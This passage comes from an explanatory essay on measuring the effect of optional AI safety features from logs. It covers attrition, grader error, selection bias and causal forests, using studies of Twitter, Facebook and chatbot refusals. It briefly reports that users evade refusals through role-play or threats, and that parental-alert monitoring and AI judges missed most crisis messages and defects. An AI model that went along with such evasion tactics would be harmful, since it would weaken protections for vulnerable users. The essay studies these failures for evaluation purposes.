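The company can check for this without reading private transcripts by comparing opt-in rates between modes among accounts with the same plan, region and level of past use. It can then give more weight to the kinds of accounts that rarely share, so that the sample resembles the full population in recorded traits. Weighting cannot correct for carelessness if the log doesn't record it. If a whole group is missing, as enterprise customers often are, the company should limit its claim to the users it studied.

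Deletion can bias the estimate because users may delete a session over what happened in it. Suppose there are 100 harmful sessions in each mode, and users delete 10% of them under manual approval but 30% in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode attracts people who care more about privacy. The log then contains 90 and 70 harmful sessions, and auto mode appears to have prevented 22% of the harm. A company may be able to detect the missing sessions by comparing, for each mode, the number of sessions in its billing records with the number of surviving transcripts. If its privacy terms allow, it can also grade sessions soon after they end and keep only the totals. Automatic deletion creates a similar gap for harm discovered late, even if the schedule is the same for everyone.

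### Users who leave

A safety feature can also change which users stay. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured one form of this by using real chatbot logs to estimate how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users wrote again after the model's first response in the two cases, adjusting for the content of the user's first message and a moderation score of how risky it was.

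Kireyev studied 15 models, some in more than one user population, using two public collections of conversations. Refusals reduced the chance of continuing by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and population that had enough data for a precise estimate, and had no clear effect in the other six.

The adjustment sometimes made a large difference. For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted estimate of the refusal's effect was only about 3 points and was not statistically significant. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so the raw comparison overstates the refusal's effect. Among users who stayed after a refusal, 58% of non-empty next messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tactics such as role-play or threats.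 When the model had complied, only 6.5% of users' next messages used such tactics.

These results concern a single conversation and come from platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so they do not show how many people would close an account. They do show that a protective response can change the later log. In an invented example, each mode starts with 1,000 users, of whom 100 have a 20% risk of harm next month and 900 have a 1% risk. Without the feature, 29 users suffer harm, or 2.9%. The feature prevents no harm, but it annoys half of the high-risk users into leaving. Among the 950 who stay, 19 suffer harm, or 2.0%, so the feature appears to cut harm by almost a third, even though the other 10 cases still happen on a competitor's product.

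If low-risk users left instead, the bias would reverse. With half of them gone, the harm rate among the remaining users would be about 4.5%, and the useless feature would appear to increase harm.

A difference in departure rates between the modes is a warning sign, especially among users who had risky sessions before the start date. The analyst needs to count everyone who was present at the start, not only those who remain, but would still have to guess what happened to those who left. Recording them as unharmed would give 1.9% in the first example. The company can instead survey a random sample of those who left or, if the recorded traits explain why people leave, give extra weight to remaining users who resemble them.

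For features that change the model's replies, a company can avoid part of the problem through simulation. To predict how often an unreleased OpenAI model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to one of the user's messages, generated the next reply with the new model, and graded it. A company could use the same procedure to generate replies to the same message with and without a safety feature. It would then have both potential outcomes for that reply, whether or not the user later left.

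Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehavior, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the worst prediction for one model was too low by a factor of 21 (1.7 cases per 100,000, when the actual rate was 35.2). Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. This is a particular concern for coding agents, whose actions depend on the state of a machine. A simulated reply also can't show what a real user would have done next.

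### Harm outside the log

Some harm happens outside the product, where the log doesn't record it. A log may show that an agent exposed a password in May but not that someone used it in July. A chatbot's log may contain a conversation about suicide but not what the person did afterwards. Companies therefore often use counts of something the log does contain, such as warnings or reports, as a measure of harm.

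A test of ChatGPT's parental alerts shows the danger of doing this. The nonprofit Common Sense Media published the test in October 2026 in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI sends these alerts to a linked parent when its systems detect a high-risk situation in a teenager's chats. After the teen version launched, testers entered 450 prompts on an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent account received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating.

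Before the launch, a similar account had also produced two alerts from 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. One alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The testers also created more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents and held explicit conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. None of them triggered an alert.

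OpenAI disputes the findings, objecting that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). The company said the delay comes from identity checks that prevent it from connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and that it had committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts are linked (Tech Times UK, 2026, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*). The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and it stood by its interpretation.

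The linking delay could explain some of the lack of alerts on the new accounts. It explains the result for the 450 prompts less convincingly, since testing on that account went on for weeks and two alerts did arrive. Two alerts for 251 serious prompts should not be read as a 0.8% detection rate, because all the prompts came from one account and a single alert might reasonably cover a whole series of messages. The test also does not measure harm, because the testers were not teenagers in crisis. It does show that the number of alerts can stay almost the same while the number of alarming messages varies enormously.

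An analyst who used alerts as the outcome would therefore find more "harm" among adopters of the parental controls, because families who have not linked their accounts cannot receive any alerts. If alerts fell after an update, teenagers might be in less distress or the system might be detecting less of it. OpenAI's evidence on crisis referrals has the same weakness. The company told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. This is relevant to whether the feature is active, but the increase could reflect better detection, more conversations about crises or more users.

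User reports are also a poor substitute. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to violating content. Some users look for violating content and so don't report it.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the feature increases or decreases the share of harm that gets recorded. An alert may lead a parent to report an incident that would otherwise have stayed private, which makes the feature look less effective than it is. A feature that leads users to do risky work in another tool looks more effective than it is, because the log misses any harm that happens there. The best solution is to link the log to data collected in the same way for people who use the feature and people who don't, such as records of database restorations and replaced passwords, or responses to follow-up surveys.

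*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) is a randomized study of Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. Some talked to a chatbot designed to change their behavior, while a control group consented to take part but had no such conversation. The researchers then looked at what people did on Reddit, including how toxic their comments were and whether moderators removed any or the site suspended the account in the following month. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of these outcomes. The transcripts alone could not have shown whether behavior on Reddit changed, however promising the conversations looked.

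### Errors by the grader

Even when the log contains the harm, a company rarely has enough people to read every session, so it uses a model as the grader. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions it marks as harmless.

In a hypothetical example, the true harm rate is 8 per 1,000 sessions without a safety feature and 6 per 1,000 with it. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. Without the feature, it correctly flags 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.005 × 992 = 4.96 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 11.36 per 1,000. With the feature, the reported rate is 9.77. The reported reduction is therefore 14%, although the true reduction is 25%.

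Suppose the feature does nothing, but the grader's sensitivity falls to 60% among adopters. This might happen if their sessions are longer, which makes harm harder to find, or if the feature adds reassuring messages to the transcript.

| Invented case | True rate, without feature | True rate, with feature | Reported rate, without feature | Reported rate, with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature works, grader equally sensitive | 8 | 6 | 11.36 | 9.77 |
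| No effect, grader less sensitive for adopters | 8 | 8 | 11.36 | 9.76 |

Rates are per 1,000 sessions. The two cases look the same in the reported data, and a larger log would not help tell them apart.

A small change in specificity can bias the estimate as much in the other direction. If the grader wrongly marks 0.7% of adopters' harmless sessions instead of 0.5%, the reported rate with the feature is 11.76, and a feature that prevents a quarter of the harm appears to increase it slightly. False alarms have this much effect because harmless sessions are so common. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and the grader wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it marks are not violations.

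However, misses can matter more in comparisons. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studies a related problem where an AI labels who received a treatment instead of who suffered harm. In its application, correcting the misses removed all the bias, while correcting the false positives removed none. Which error matters more depends on how each differs between the groups, so the company has to measure both.

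To do so, human reviewers grade a random sample of sessions from each mode without knowing the mode or the model's verdict. The company can then use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978 that epidemiologists developed for screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for AI graders:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

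For non-adopters in the example, the corrected rate is (0.01136 − 0.005) ÷ 0.795 = 0.008, which is correct. For adopters in the case with no effect, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the corrected rate is (0.00976 − 0.005) ÷ 0.595, which is also 0.008, so the false effect disappears. But if the company used a sensitivity of 70% for both groups, the corrected rates would be about 9.2 and 6.8 per 1,000. The correction would make this result look more trustworthy than the uncorrected one, even though it shows a 25% reduction from a feature that does nothing.

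The formula is also unstable when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the denominator is then small, so small errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity can change the result a lot. The formula also cannot recover missed defects when the grader reports none, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative whatever the grader's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge monitoring a commercial agent reported no defects in one set of data where human reviewers confirmed 23.

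Calibration requires a large sample when harm is rare. A random sample of 1,000 non-adopter sessions would contain about five false alarms and about eight harmful sessions, and the company would have to estimate sensitivity from those eight. With sampling error in the number of false alarms alone, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 12 per 1,000.

An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many model labels with a few trusted ones. For an average, it takes this form:

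estimate = average model label over all sessions − average of (model label − human label) over the sample that humans graded

Suppose humans grade a random 5,000 of 100,000 non-adopter sessions and find 40 harmful ones, while the model marked 57 in the same sample. The model overcounted by 17, or 3.4 per 1,000 sessions, so the corrected rate is 11.36 − 3.4 = 7.96 per 1,000. In the case where the feature has no effect, humans also find 40 harmful sessions in a sample of 5,000 adopter sessions, and the model marked 49. The corrected rate for adopters is 9.76 − 1.8 = 7.96 per 1,000, the same as for non-adopters, so the false effect disappears here too.

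This method requires the human-graded sessions to come from the same population as the rest. It doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but its precision depends on the model. In the example, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.3 per 1,000 for non-adopters and ±2.6 for adopters, compared with ±2.5 for either group using the 5,000 human grades alone. The model makes the estimate slightly more precise for non-adopters and slightly less precise for adopters, because it misses more of the harm in their sessions. None of these intervals is narrow enough to distinguish a rate of 6 per 1,000 from a rate of 8. To narrow them, the company could have humans check many of the sessions that the model marked and sample the others according to risk, weighting each session to account for its chance of selection. *Who Is the Regression About?* likewise recommends auditing each combination of group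 and label separately.

Human grades are not perfect either. Dobi and colleagues found that even a majority vote of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single review. A calibration sample also goes out of date when the company changes the grading model or its instructions.

### When the gaps remain

If the company cannot recover the missing outcomes or calibrate the grader well enough, it can calculate how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion. For missing outcomes, the most cautious approach is to estimate the effect twice, first assuming that every missing account in one group suffered harm and no missing account in the other did, then assuming the reverse.

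In an invented example, each mode has 10,000 accounts. Under manual approval, the company has data for 9,500 of them and finds harm in 76, or 0.8%. In auto mode, it has data for 9,000 and finds harm in 54, or 0.6%. Anywhere from none to all of the missing accounts could have suffered harm, so the true rate is between 0.76% and 5.76% under manual approval, and between 0.54% and 10.54% in auto mode. The effect of auto mode could be anything from a reduction of 5.2 percentage points to an increase of 9.8. When harm is rare, even a small share of missing accounts can make these bounds too wide to show whether auto mode reduced harm.

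A more informative calculation assumes a limit on how much the missing accounts differ from the observed ones. If their harm rate is at most three times the rate among observed accounts in the same mode, the difference between the modes lies between −0.34 and −0.04 percentage points, so auto mode still has less harm. The sign could change if the harm rate among missing auto mode accounts reached about 3.7 times the observed rate and the missing manual accounts had no harm. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, given what the company knows about the people who left or withheld their data.

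The same approach works for grader errors. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines three comparisons between the arms of an experiment with language models. If the measured rate in each arm could be wrong by up to five percentage points, the difference between two arms could be wrong by up to ten. Of the three differences, about 2, 7 and 17 points, only the largest is certain to keep its sign. Kireyev also calculated that between 24% and 51% of the supposed refusals would have to be mislabeled to overturn each of the seven significant results, at least twice the rate at which a second AI judge disagreed with the labels. When Kireyev changed the labels and reran the analysis for two of the models, the results were overturned at lower error rates, in one case 17.6% instead of 31.5%. A simple formula for this threshold can therefore overstate how much mislabeling a result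 can withstand.

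## How users' choices bias the comparison

A company with a complete log could still misjudge the feature's effect, because users chose whether to use it. Their reasons determine whether comparing users with and without the feature makes it look better or worse than it is.

### Why people adopt a feature

Some users switch a safety feature on because they are careful. They probably also keep backups and test changes on a copy, so they would have suffered less harm than other users even without the feature. A simple comparison of users with and without the feature therefore overstates its benefit. Other users switch it on because they are in danger, as with Lockdown Mode, and this makes the comparison understate the benefit.

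People also adopt a feature because they expect it to help them in particular. The comparison can then overstate the average effect across all users, even if adopters and non-adopters would have suffered the same harm without the feature. Suppose that harm without the feature is 10 per 1,000 accounts in both groups. A fifth of users adopt the feature, which halves their harm but would do nothing for anyone else. The comparison shows a reduction of 5 per 1,000, which is the correct effect on adopters. But the average effect across all users is a reduction of only 1 per 1,000, and switching the feature on for everyone else would prevent no further harm.

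Imbens and Xu (2025) explain in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that estimating the effect on adopters requires only that, among users with the same recorded traits, adoption is unrelated to Y(0), the harm without the feature. Estimating the average effect also requires that adoption is unrelated to Y(1), the harm with the feature. People who adopt because they expect to benefit violate this second condition.

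Experienced users may change a setting simply because they know it exists. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Manual approval was the default, so users had to choose to give it up. These figures predate auto mode, so the classifier wasn't reviewing the agents' actions in those sessions.

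Anthropic interprets the rise as users gradually coming to trust the tool. However, the data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the article appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a difference between heavy and light users, who could have preferred different settings from the start.

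Experience may raise or lower the risk of harm. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which may let them stop some mistakes. But Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may bring a disproportionate share of complex tasks, and complex tasks offer more opportunities for damage. The log shows how many sessions each account has had, so an analyst can compare users with similar experience. This comparison is not enough if experience also changes which people adopt the feature.

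### An invented example

In this invented example, a company offers a coding agent with an optional safety feature and has a complete and accurate record of harm for one million accounts. Without the feature, serious harm affects 4 in 1,000 accounts of careful users and 12 in 1,000 accounts of careless users. The log shows whether a user is new or experienced, but not whether they are careful.

New users see the feature on a setup screen, and careful and careless people are equally likely to turn it on. For these users, it cuts harm by a quarter. Experienced users have to look for it in a menu, where half of the careful ones turn it on but only a tenth of the careless ones do. It doesn't reduce harm for experienced users, perhaps because their accidents happen in work it doesn't check.

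| Invented example | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Non-adopters | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Careful share of adopters | 50% | 75% |
| Careful share of non-adopters | 50% | 25% |
| Harm per 1,000 adopters | 6 | 6 |
| Harm per 1,000 non-adopters | 8 | 10 |
| Apparent effect per 1,000 | −2 | −4 |
| True effect per 1,000 | −2 | 0 |

Among new users, both groups would have had 8 cases per 1,000 without the feature, and the feature cuts the adopters' rate by a quarter, to 6. Among experienced users, the adopters' rate is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6, and the non-adopters' rate is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 10. The entire difference of 4 comes from the groups' different mixes of careful and careless people.

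The group with the largest apparent benefit therefore gets no benefit. Suppose the company can extend the feature to the remaining users in only one group. Based on the log, this would appear to prevent 1,200 cases among the 300,000 experienced non-adopters and 1,000 among the 500,000 new ones. The figure for new users is correct, but the feature would prevent no cases among experienced users, so the company would choose the wrong group.

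The overall estimate is also wrong. Across all accounts, adopters have 6 cases per 1,000 and non-adopters have 8.75, a raw difference of −2.75. Adjusting for experience with the formula from the first section gives 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−4) = −2.8, which is slightly further from the true average effect of −1.2. The adjusted estimate of the effect on adopters is −3, while the true effect is −1.

Collecting more data would not reveal the error. With this many accounts, the 95% margin of error is only about ±0.5 per 1,000 for new users and ±0.6 for experienced ones, so chance can't plausibly explain either result. If the log recorded carefulness, the analyst could compare experienced adopters with experienced non-adopters who were equally careful. Both groups would have a rate of 4 per 1,000 among careful users and 12 per 1,000 among careless ones, so the false effect would disappear.

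### Four features at Twitter

Real logs record user traits that may partly reveal things like carefulness. To learn whether adjusting for these traits is enough, researchers need a randomized experiment and an observational comparison on the same users. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) reports four such cases at Twitter, each with millions of users.

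Three of the features were personalized: push notifications, email notifications and the timeline, in which an algorithm selects and ranks posts. The fourth was a quality filter, which hides notifications that a model predicts are low quality, such as those for duplicated or automated tweets. It is the closest to a safety feature.

In each experiment, Twitter randomly assigned some users to a control group that never received the feature and others to a treatment group that had it on by default but could opt out. Between 1% and 10% of the treatment group opted out. To estimate the effect on people who kept the feature, Milli and colleagues took the difference between the two randomized groups and divided it by the share of the treatment group who kept it. They then set the control group aside and compared the people who kept the feature with those who opted out, the only comparison a company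 with just a log could make.

The outcome for push and email notifications was the minutes users spent on Twitter. For the timeline, it was minutes spent on the timeline, and for the quality filter, how often users blocked strangers who had mentioned them in a tweet.

The researchers adjusted for twelve recorded traits. Six were meant to account for "power users", a small group of active, technically skilled people who change their settings more than others. These were the account's age, its numbers of tweets, followers and accounts followed, and whether it had a profile picture and was verified. Four were privacy settings, included in case people who value privacy both opt out more and use Twitter differently. The last two were whether Twitter had restricted the account for breaking its rules and whether the user had marked their tweets as sensitive.

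They tried a raw comparison, exact matching on three of the traits, regression on all twelve, and weighting by the propensity score. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on almost every trait, which researchers generally accept as good balance. An analyst without the experiment might well have concluded that the adjustment worked.

However, all the observational estimates were far from the experimental results. In the experiments, personalized notifications, emails and timelines increased the time people spent on Twitter, but every observational estimate showed a decrease. For the quality filter, the observational estimates correctly showed a reduction in blocking but overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

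Milli and colleagues suggest that people who opted out of the filter may already have been receiving more low-quality notifications. They would then have blocked more strangers than other users even if everyone had had the same setting, and the comparison counted that difference as an effect of the filter. The same could happen with auto mode now that it is the default. If developers with unusually risky work switch it off because it keeps blocking them, comparing them with the remaining users will overstate how much auto mode reduces harm.

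### The objection about timing

Horta Ribeiro attributes these results to a design fault. People have to visit Twitter to change a setting, so those who spend more time there have more chances to opt out. In three of the four comparisons, time spent was also the outcome. The users who opted out were therefore probably heavy users, and keeping the feature appeared to reduce activity. Activity may also explain part of the error for the quality filter, because heavier users probably receive more mentions from strangers and so have more people to block. The post mistakenly calls the comparison group the experiment's control group, but the objection applies to the users who opted out.

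Horta Ribeiro proposes dividing the history of each user who opted out into the periods before and after that decision. The analyst then compares these users with people who kept the feature and were similarly active during the earlier period.

Milli and colleagues say they could not adjust for activity just before opting out because people who kept the feature have no opt-out date, so they used lifetime totals, such as the number of tweets. But analysts can assign those people a date through matching. If one user opts out on May 10, the analyst can give the matched user the same date, adjust for both users' activity just before it, and follow both from then on, as in an emulated trial.

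It is less clear how much of the error the solution would remove, because neither the paper nor the reply applies it to Twitter's data. Two people may have spent the same number of minutes on Twitter in April, but one may have opted out because the notifications had become irritating. The timeline comparison has a separate weakness, because it includes only people who used one type of timeline throughout the period, and the timeline itself may have influenced who did so.

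### Whether analysts need to predict users' choices

Milli and colleagues also describe a more general problem, which they call a "Catch-22". Platforms give users control partly because no model adequately describes what each person wants. But an observational study seems to need such a model, because it has to account for everything that influences both the choice and the outcome.

Horta Ribeiro replies that this confuses causal inference with prediction and demonstrates the point with a simulation. In the simulation, one recorded trait and random noise determine who gets the treatment, which has a true effect of 0.5. As the noise grows, predictions of who gets the treatment become only slightly better than guessing, but a regression that includes the trait still recovers the effect.

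The invented example supports this reply. If the log recorded carefulness, the analyst would know that a careful experienced user had a 50% chance of adopting the feature, but could not predict any one person's choice. Comparing careful adopters with careful non-adopters would still give the right answer. Unpredictable choices help the comparison because they leave similar people in both groups.

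But the simulation assumes that the analyst has recorded the only trait that affects both the choice and the outcome, which is hard to do in practice. The published paper acknowledges that the Catch-22 is not a formal contradiction, but argues that analysts must identify every common cause of the choice and the outcome, and that companies rarely understand their users well enough to do this. The simulation does not refute that argument, which applies equally to optional safety features.

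### Thousands of variables at Facebook

Large platforms usually record many more than twelve traits, and two studies of advertising at Facebook tested whether richer data would solve the problem. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 randomized experiments in which Facebook withheld a company's ads from a control group. Many people in the test group didn't see the ads either, for instance because they didn't visit Facebook or because other advertisers outbid the company. The researchers could therefore compare people in the test group who saw the ads with those who didn't, adjust for recorded traits, and check the result against the experiment.

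Lift is the percentage by which an ad campaign increased an outcome, such as purchases, among people who saw the ads. For one retailer, the experiment showed a lift of 73%. The raw comparison gave 316%, and matching on age and gender gave 222%. Most methods that used all the recorded variables gave between 74% and 100%, closer to the experimental result.

In two other campaigns, the experiments each showed a lift of 2.4%. In one, the closest observational estimate was 1,306%. In the other, the raw comparison gave 126%, while adjusting for all the variables gave about −13%, as if the ads had put customers off. An analyst therefore can't assume that an adjusted estimate errs in the same direction as the raw one.

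The estimates were off by more than a factor of three in seven of the 14 experiments that measured purchases. As at Twitter, the recorded traits were well balanced after adjustment. Gordon and colleagues also calculated how informative an additional variable would have to be to remove the remaining error. For the retailer, a variable only as informative as the census data they already had would have been enough. For the campaign with the estimate of 1,306%, the variable would have needed about 5 to 10 times the explanatory power of all the recorded variables combined.

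Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the test with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 variables for each user. They used deep learning for two methods of adjustment, a form of propensity score matching and double machine learning. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict the outcome, and combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimate.

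| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early outcomes, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle outcomes, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late outcomes, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjusting with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about 80% of cases. But it removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome.

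The researchers call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook's auctions decided who saw each ad, using continuously updated predictions about each user. Facebook did not keep much of the information that went into each auction, and a better algorithm could not make up for the missing data.

Users choose optional safety features deliberately, whereas few people decide to see an ad, so the size of the errors at Facebook is a poor guide to their size for safety features. However, there is little reason to expect adjustment to be more reliable for safety features. Facebook designed the auctions that caused its selection problem and could in principle have recorded every input, while an AI company can record that a user opened a settings menu but not most of what led the user to do so.

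### When every method agrees

Analysts can be wrong to feel reassured when several methods agree, as the job-training data that LaLonde studied in 1986 show. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed a later version of the data, comparing 185 men from the training program with almost 16,000 men from a national survey. In 1975, before the training, the men in the program earned about $1,500 on average, while the men in the survey earned about $13,700.

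To deal with this, the researchers kept only trainees and survey members who resembled each other in their recorded traits. They then applied methods ranging from simple regression to machine learning. The estimates were all similar and centered on the experimental result that training raised annual earnings by $1,911.

Despite this apparent success, the same methods failed a placebo test, in which the analyst estimates an effect that must be zero. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, which the later training could not have changed. The estimates were close to zero with the experiment's control group, but every method gave a large negative estimate with the survey members.

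The failure suggests that the men may have differed in unrecorded ways, such as perseverance, and that the match with the experiment may have been luck. It does not prove that the main estimate is wrong, because the main analysis adjusts for earnings in 1975, and the placebo test cannot, since they are its outcome. A second survey gives more reason for doubt. The methods again agreed with one another after trimming, but all their estimates were that training reduced earnings, while the corresponding experimental estimate was an increase of $306. These estimates were too imprecise for the difference to be statistically significant.

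When the methods agree, the answer does not depend much on which statistical model is used. But they all use the same recorded traits, so if an important trait is missing, they can all be wrong by a similar amount. In the invented example, matching, regression and weighting would all give an estimated effect of −4 for experienced users.

Subgroup effects were even less reliable. Imbens and Xu used a method called a causal forest to estimate how the effect of training varied with trainees' recorded traits. With the experimental control group, the estimated effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the full survey group, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though the two estimated average effects were close.

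Keeping only comparable men narrowed the second range to between −$2,877 and $5,758 and brought the estimates closer to the experimental ones. With so few trainees, some of the spread is probably noise. But the researchers also found in other versions of the data that subgroup effects were much harder to recover than average effects. So a company that has shown its estimate of the average effect is roughly right can't assume its subgroup estimates are too.

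### What a rich log would have to contain

Extra variables help most when they reflect why people adopted the feature. Imbens and Xu recommend starting any observational study by investigating how people came to receive the treatment. For a safety feature, the log should record when an account changed the setting, from which screen, whether a user or an administrator made the change, and whether the company had just recommended it. The company can also ask a random sample of adopters and non-adopters for their reasons.

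A long record of the outcome before treatment can help too. Imbens and Xu describe a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that measured how winning a larger prize affected their earnings. The researchers had six years of earnings from before the win, and this time the placebo tests supported the assumption of unconfoundedness. The earlier earnings probably captured much of the difference between winners of large and small prizes.

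Serious harm is usually too rare to be as informative. Suppose the company in the invented example compares only experienced users who suffered no harm in an earlier period of the same length, before anyone had the feature. This excludes 0.4% of careful users and 1.2% of careless ones, so the makeup of the two groups barely changes and the false effect is still −4.0 per 1,000.

Everyday behavior can reveal more about how careful users are. Suppose the log also shows which users save a copy of their code before each task, and that 90% of careful users and 10% of careless ones do this. Among experienced users with the habit, 96% of adopters are careful, compared with 75% of non-adopters, so harm is 4.3 per 1,000 for adopters and 6.0 for non-adopters. Among those without the habit, harm is 10.0 per 1,000 for adopters and 11.7 for non-adopters. Adjusting for the habit reduces the false effect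 from −4 to −1.7. More than 40% of the bias remains, even though the habit correctly identifies careful and careless users nine times out of ten. After the adjustment, adopters and non-adopters would match perfectly on the habit, and the analyst could not tell from the log how much bias was left.

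## How a causal forest estimates subgroup effects

Companies often want to know which users a safety feature helps most. An analyst with a few groups in mind can compare adopters with non-adopters in each one. But a log may record hundreds of traits, and the effect may depend on a combination that nobody thought to check. A causal forest searches for such combinations with many decision trees, each of which sorts users into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions about their traits. Wager and Athey (2015) introduced the method in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016) developed the version in grf, a free software package, in *Generalized Random Forests*.

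### Predicting harm and adoption

The analyst first fits two models that make predictions from users' recorded traits. One predicts a user's harm without using whether the user has the feature. The other predicts the probability that the user adopts the feature, called the propensity score. In grf, both models are ordinary random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

The analyst then subtracts each prediction from what happened. For user i, the harm residual is Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ), where m(x) is the average harm among all users with traits x. The adoption residual is Zᵢ − e(Xᵢ). If users with certain traits have a 25% chance of adopting the feature, the residual is 0.75 for those who adopt it and −0.25 for those who don't.

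Suppose heavy users adopt the feature more often and also suffer more harm. Subtracting the predictions removes both patterns, leaving a comparison of harm between users who adopted the feature and other users with the same traits. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, trace this idea to a 1988 paper by the economist Peter Robinson and note that it also works for yes-or-no outcomes.

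Athey and colleagues tested this step on simulated data in which the treatment had no effect, but a recorded trait influenced both who received it and the outcome. Using residuals cut the forest's mean squared error by 75% to 88%, but it made almost no difference in simulations without confounding.

The models that predict a user's harm and adoption should be fitted without that user's record. Otherwise, a flexible model could partly memorize who suffered harm, and the residuals would be too small. By default, grf makes each user's predictions using only the trees grown without that user. An alternative is cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the data into, say, five parts and predicts each part with models fitted to the other four. In simulations in *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024), cross-fitting was needed to remove a bias that the default method left.

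### Growing the trees

Each tree starts with a random sample of users and divides them into two groups with a question about one trait, such as whether the account has had more than 50 sessions. A tree for predicting harm would choose the question that best separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. A causal tree chooses the question that best separates users with different estimated effects. It gives each possible question a score:

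score = (n₁ × n₂ ÷ n²) × (effect in group 1 − effect in group 2)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users in the two groups and n is their total. The score is high when the estimated effects are far apart and neither group is tiny. The tree then divides each group again in the same way until the groups would become too small. The final groups are the tree's leaves. To save time, grf uses an approximation instead of recalculating the effect for every possible question.

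A single tree is unstable because a slightly different sample of users could produce different splits. A forest therefore contains hundreds or thousands of trees, each built from its own random sample of users, with a random selection of traits considered at each split.

### From trees to an estimate

The forest then serves as a measure of how similar two users are. To estimate the effect for a user with traits x, the analyst finds the leaf that x falls into in every tree. Other users get more weight the more often they share that leaf, and sharing a small leaf counts for more than sharing a large one. With B trees, the weight of user i is:

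αᵢ(x) = (1 ÷ B) × Σ over trees of (1 ÷ number of users in the leaf if i shares it with x, otherwise 0)

Suppose a forest has three trees. User i is in the same leaf as x in the first two trees, where the leaves contain 100 and 200 users, and in a different leaf from x in the third. User i's weight is then (0.01 + 0.005 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.005. The weights of all users add up to 1.

The estimated effect at x is then:

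τ̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) (Zᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) ÷ Σᵢ αᵢ(x) (Zᵢ − e(Xᵢ))²

This is the slope of a weighted regression of harm residuals on adoption residuals, in which the users most similar to x get the most weight. If almost all of these users made the same choice about the feature, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is unstable, which is one reason the method needs overlap. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) gives the same formula, except that it also subtracts the weighted local averages.

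### The invented example by hand

In the invented example from the previous section, the log records whether users are new or experienced, but not whether they are careful. A quarter of experienced users adopt the feature, and their average harm as a group, adopters and non-adopters together, is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10 = 9 per 1,000.

| Invented example, experienced users | Adopters | Non-adopters |
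|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Adoption residual | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average harm residual, per 1,000 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Product of the two residuals | −2.25 | −0.25 |
| Square of the adoption residual | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

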